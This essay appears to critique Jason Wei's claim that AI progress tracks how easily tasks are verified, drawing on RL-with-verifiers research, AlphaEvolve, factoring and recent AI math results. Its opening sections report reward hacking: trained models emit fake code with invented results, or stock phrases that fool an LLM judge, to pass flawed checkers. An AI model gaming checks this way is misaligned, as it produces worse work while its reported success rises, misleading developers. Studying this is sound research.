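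The two keywords had different effects because the models wrote different things around them. A model that began with "Certainly" usually still did the sum properly. To include "python", the models wrote something that looked like computer code and followed it with an invented result. Training rewarded this until they had almost stopped giving correct answers.

Researchers call this general problem with flawed checks reward hacking. RL makes a model produce more of whatever the verifier accepts. If some attempts pass without doing the task, and passing that way is easier, they can come to dominate the model's outputs, and the reward rises while the work gets worse. This can happen without the model understanding the check or intending to cheat. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which the judge was a language model that tended to accept stock opening phrases. By the end of training, 94% of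 the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically that what developers observe during this kind of training is not, in general, enough to detect wrongly accepted solutions. Their remedy requires separate audits of whether solutions are correct.

Wei defines low noise as a correlation between verdict and quality, but that correlation can change as the model learns. When Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance, so that the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct one, the checker made fewer errors at the start but training produced worse results. The outcome depends on how the verifier scores the solutions that training will eventually produce, which don't exist yet when developers choose the verifier. A flaw is also harmless if the model never triggers it. One model that already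 followed instructions never wrote "python", which would have triggered the flaw, during training, and it learned normally. These experiments used small models and artificial errors, although a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo showed the same pattern.

A verifier can also be reliable in only one direction. Xu and colleagues looked at programming-contest problems with a few public tests. Programs that failed a test were always wrong, but about 21% of the programs from one 4-billion-parameter model that passed were wrong too. They therefore trained the model to avoid rejected solutions without rewarding accepted ones. Across five benchmarks in coding, logic and maths, the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% under the usual method. The word "proportional" implies a single scale of verifiability, which would not capture this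 difference between the reliability of rejections and acceptances.

### Training without a strict verifier

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) tests whether ease of training depends on a strict check by applying RL without one, using only questions and expert answers. A critic sees an expert's answer next to the model's and must identify the expert's or declare a tie. The critic earns a reward for choosing correctly, and the model earns one for fooling it. A single language model plays both parts and improves at both.

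They tested the method on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four whole numbers to make 24. A program could easily check the answers, but the method didn't use one. It was 13.7 percentage points more accurate than other methods without a verifier, and almost as accurate as RLVR. On a broad set of maths problems, the gain was 8.2 points. In poetry, GPT-5 compared the model's poems with expert poems, and the model's win rate was 19.1 points higher than under the other methods.

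The poetry result counts against a literal proportionality, since people don't agree on what makes a good poem. But the critic scores each attempt, which makes it a verifier in the broad sense, and the expert answers help prepare for verification, much like an answer key. The study therefore broadens what counts as a verifier more than it refutes the law. RL always needs a reward, though, so if every source of reward counts as a verifier, the law's first sentence means little more than that. It stays informative only if people rate a task's verifiability before training, for instance by the five properties, and then measure how much training the task takes.

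That measurement is hardest on tasks without a reliable check, where the law most needs testing. The poetry result, for example, depends on another language model's judgments. Even on verifiable tasks, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that several widely cited gains shrank or disappeared under fairer comparisons, such as giving the untrained model as many attempts as the trained one. The number of attempts also changes the comparison on the sums. With 16 attempts at each, the untrained Qwen model solved 93.8% of them at least once, and the model trained with the exact checker solved 91.0%. Training made correct answers far more frequent but did not increase the share of sums the model could solve within 16 attempts.

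Rubrics are another way to extend RL to tasks without an answer key. A rubric divides a judgement, such as whether medical advice is good, into separate criteria, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each one. In one medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, the share of newly credited criteria that a weak judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The stronger judge made scoring less noisy, but the rubric still didn't capture what made an answer good.

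"Hard to verify" thus covers problems with different remedies. The diet is hard to verify mainly because a trial is slow and expensive, so a larger budget or a good early indicator of health would help. A larger budget would not, however, settle which of two poems is better.

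## The prediction that easily verified tasks will be solved

Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. This is hard to disprove because it has no deadline and covers only solvable tasks. If AI still hasn't solved some easily checked problem in 2040, a defender can answer that the problem has no solution or that AI needs more time. Often nobody knows in advance which problems have solutions. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a collection of unsolved maths problems, each with a program that can check any proposed solution. In September 2026, Epoch AI removed a problem that called for a counterexample because its staff were no longer confident that one small enough for the program to check exists.

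Wei also gives a version of the prediction that could be proved false. He believes that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved "in the next few years", which, read generously, means by about 2030. This version is still limited to solvable problems, but mathematicians know that some problems have solutions. For example, every whole number above 1 has prime factors.

Wei's later section on P = NP leaves time out of the claim, which seems to withdraw this deadline. He most likely means computing time, because his next sentence compares the computation needed for solving and for checking. But he then writes that AI would "eventually" find the best catalysts and car shapes, which also gives no date. The same copy of the post still contains "the next few years", so he evidently saw no conflict.

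The two kinds of time are connected, though. A computation that would take all the world's computers a million years won't finish by 2030. The version with a deadline therefore implies the strong claim that no solvable problem with the five properties needs more computing than people can supply in a few years.

### The argument from benchmarks

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. Later results fit this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath's problems with known answers, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench.

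The pattern of solved benchmarks doesn't show that easy checking caused the progress, because researchers mostly build benchmarks they can grade. If AI had improved equally at everything, the list of solved benchmarks would look much the same.

Wei's older essay on benchmarks gives two more reasons for caution. He recalls that language models became good at summarising and translating faster than researchers could develop good tests, so the field stopped measuring those tasks. Benchmark results therefore barely reflect AI's rapid progress on these hard-to-grade tasks. He also observes that successful benchmarks tend to be ones on which a major paper claimed a victory, as chain-of-thought prompting work did with GSM8K, so AI's progress on a benchmark helps make it popular.

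Wei goes too far when he says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. On LMArena, which his older essay calls LMSYS, users see two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Voters disagree, and Wei wrote that nobody is sure how much style counts compared with correctness. Averaging many votes removes random noise but not a taste that most voters share. Even so, he reported that engineers with a product background considered LMArena the gold standard.

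GDPval, which OpenAI published two months after Wei's post, is another exception. Experts from 44 occupations compare a model's work, such as a legal brief, with a professional's, without knowing which is which. These comparisons are slow and partly a matter of opinion, yet AI companies soon quoted the results when launching new models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis also runs a version in which a language model makes the comparisons, so the demand for fast checks that Wei describes exists here too.

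### AlphaEvolve and the hexagons

Unsolved problems make a better test than benchmarks with known answers. AlphaEvolve is Wei's example, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. A person writes a function that scores any solution, supplies a starting program and marks the parts that the system may change.
2. The system picks an earlier program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
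3. A language model proposes edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies many quick proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The system runs the edited program and scores the result. It can start with small tests, to discard bad programs cheaply.
5. The program and its score go into the database, and the process repeats from step 2.

For many maths problems, the program is a search method rather than the solution itself. It receives the best solution so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to find a better one.

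One such problem is to pack 11 regular hexagons of side length 1 into the smallest possible regular hexagon. Two numbers give each small hexagon's position and a third gives its rotation, so 33 numbers describe an arrangement. A program checks that no hexagons overlap or stick out, and the score is the side length of the outer hexagon. The old record was 3.943, which R&D World attributes to the independent geometer Maurizio Morandi in 2015. AlphaEvolve reduced it to 3.931.

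Others have since improved on that. Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, give these side lengths to four decimal places:

| Method | 11 hexagons | 12 hexagons |
|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 3.9434 | 4.0000 |
| AlphaEvolve | 3.9301 | 3.9419 |
| Conventional optimisation software | 3.9249 | 3.9417 |
| ImprovEvolve | 3.9245 | 3.9416 |

In ImprovEvolve, a language model writes three pieces of code: one creates a starting arrangement, one improves an arrangement, and one disturbs it at random. A fixed procedure then repeatedly disturbs and improves the arrangement, keeping the result only if it is no worse. The conventional software did almost as well without a language model. According to ZIB, a research institute in Berlin, such software also beat AlphaEvolve on several other problems within weeks of AlphaEvolve's announcement. A fast, exact score helps any optimisation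 method, including those that don't use AI.

Wei says that the hexagon problem has all five properties, but this is true only of finding a smaller outer hexagon than the current best. He states the task as finding the smallest, and there is no quick way to check that an arrangement is the smallest possible. An outer hexagon of side L has L² times the area of a small one, so to hold 11 of them L must be at least √11, or about 3.317, which is well below 3.9245. AI has broken the record, but that alone doesn't solve the problem as Wei states it.

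On more than 50 maths problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It needed only thousands of proposed solutions, so its developers could use around 100 hours of computing to check a single one. Verification within seconds, one of Wei's five properties, is therefore less essential than he suggests.

The developers also made the reward more continuous. They wanted methods for multiplying small matrices with as few multiplications as possible, but that count is a whole number and rarely falls. So they also scored how often a program reached its best count from different random starts. One of the resulting programs found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the established method needed 49.

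AlphaEvolve used language models that were already trained, and its search didn't change their parameters. Its success therefore supports the prediction that AI will solve easily checked problems more than it supports the claim that AI is easier to train on such problems.

Wei's remark "train=test!" explains why this kind of search is useful. Normally, developers train a model on some problems and test it on others, because a model that has merely memorised its training problems is useless elsewhere. A scientist who wants the best packing of 11 hexagons doesn't need a method that works on anything else. Kravatskiy and colleagues found a clear example of such overfitting. A program that a rival system had evolved for 11 hexagons produced overlapping ones when they ran it on 12. This doesn't make its packing of 11 any worse. (The argument does depend on an accurate check, since a search can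 also overfit to a checker's mistakes.)

### Factoring as a counterexample

In a sequel to the essay that Wei recommends, Keles argues that even perfect verifiability is not enough. His example is factoring, which means writing a whole number as a product of primes. To check an answer, a computer multiplies the factors and confirms that each is prime (Keles leaves out the second step, which is also fast). But checking a wrong answer doesn't reveal how close it is to the right one. The factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. The guess 3 × 2,683 gives 8,049, which is only 2 too low, while 79 × 101 gives 7,979, which is 72 too low, even though its factors are much closer to the right ones.

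A model that guessed the factors of a 600-digit number would almost certainly fail every time, so it would learn nothing. Keles considers the reply that a model could learn arithmetic and then carry out a known factoring method. He answers that this is not what people mean by a model getting better at something, since a model that improves at chess learns patterns in the game. He therefore revises his earlier slogan to "Verifiable Progress is the Limit", meaning that comparing two attempts has to reveal something about how to do better.

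Keles is wrong, though, that nobody has found a method essentially better than brute force. Trial division, the simplest method, may have to try every number up to √n, which is about 10^135 steps for a 270-digit number. The number field sieve, the fastest published method for large numbers on ordinary computers, takes roughly exp(1.92 (ln n)^(1/3) (ln ln n)^(2/3)) steps, or about 10^25 for the same number. It makes measurable progress by collecting many small relations between numbers until there are enough to reveal the factors. Keles's point holds for guessed factors, but not for factoring in general.

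His example is a problem for Wei's prediction as worded, because every whole number above 1 has a factorization and anyone can check it. A defender could say that "possible" means possible in practice, but then the prediction would exclude anything that proved too hard for AI. The version with five properties avoids this problem, since guessed factors offer no continuous reward. But writing a faster factoring program has all five properties, including a continuous reward, since programs can be scored by how long they take on a set of test numbers. Whether that task is "solvable" depends on how much faster a program can be, which nobody knows.

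AI affected factoring in 2026, but no published result made factoring easy. In September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit test number, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that Claude coordinated the computing and didn't discover a new algorithm. The formula above implies that a 2,048-bit number, a common size for encryption keys, would take tens of billions of times as much work as RSA-896.

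In November, Google DeepMind's agents and human cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor older 1,024-bit RSA keys. The newer 2,048-bit keys remain secure, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Papers that Google generated with AI also proved, without unproven assumptions, how long the number field sieve takes to run. The proof did not make the sieve faster, according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026).

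Late that month the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly had important unpublished results about code-breaking. Others turned this into a rumour that one of the companies could factor large numbers quickly. Aaronson rejected the rumour, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026). By 28 November no lab had published a factoring algorithm, according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026).

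### What AI has solved since the post

BrowseComp, one of Wei's own examples, went from hard to nearly solved in about 15 months. When OpenAI released it in April 2025, human testers without AI help gave up on about 71% of the questions after two hours of searching. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5% (also listed in Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*). By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.2% on Steel.dev's leaderboard, which also mentions a table that lists the model at 90.4%. OpenRouter, which provides access to many models, ran its own tests in August, and the best combination of model and search tool, Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity, scored 89.0%. Some of the gain could come from leaked answers, since the models search the web during the test.

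Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems tests the prediction more directly. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Checking every pair of rows takes about 149 million comparisons, which a computer can make in about a second. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited three people and Claude with a solution.

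The check confirms that the matrix is correct, but not who deserves credit for it. Mathematicians who used AI to solve another of the problems said they could not clearly separate their reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI has since added the label "human + AI" for such cases. It has also removed two problems because their checking programs would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, from July 2026, is even easier to check. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, which dates from 1939, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can reverse the first. The counterexample turns (x, y, z) into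 these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check these three results by hand in a few minutes, though the determinant takes longer. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked both with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the map and credited the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to it. The example refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions but leaves the two-dimensional case open.

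Before July nobody knew that a counterexample existed. If the conjecture had been true, no such map would have existed, and settling the question would have required a proof. So how easy a mathematical answer is to check can depend on what the answer is.

The Jacobian result was one of many. djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, and people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. If AI had succeeded mainly by finding counterexamples, these results would be weak evidence of what it can do in the rest of mathematics.

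But counterexamples were a minority of the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples, or 21%, and reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on roughly 9% of them, and some of those results covered only special cases. This is remarkable for a single release, but far from "all".

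A proof written in Lean is easy to check even when it is far too long for a person to read. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, came with 17 million lines of Lean (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). A finished proof either passes or fails, so the check itself gives no continuous reward, which is one of the five properties Wei lists. These results therefore go beyond the five-property version of his claim, and they support his broader prediction that easily verified tasks will be solved.

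### The jagged edge

Wei expected AI to become much stronger at tasks that are easy to check. Mathematics fits this prediction well. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that AI models were at about the level of contest problems, and The Algorithmic Bridge considered this out of date by May. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

It is less clear that progress has been slow where checking is hard. When OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, experts judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's on just under half of the tasks. In December OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. The score rose this much in three months even though the tasks have no answer key and experts can disagree about them. However, the medical experiment with rubrics shows that a model's score can rise while other judges come to prefer its earlier answers.

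Progress is hard to measure on tasks that are hard to check. A model might improve at giving career advice without anyone being able to show it, which would make AI's abilities look more uneven than they are. Mathematics also has advantages besides easy checking. Attempts need no laboratory, the written record is large, and AI companies have spent heavily on it. Diet trials lack most of these advantages, so AI's slower progress there would not by itself show that verifiability was the reason.
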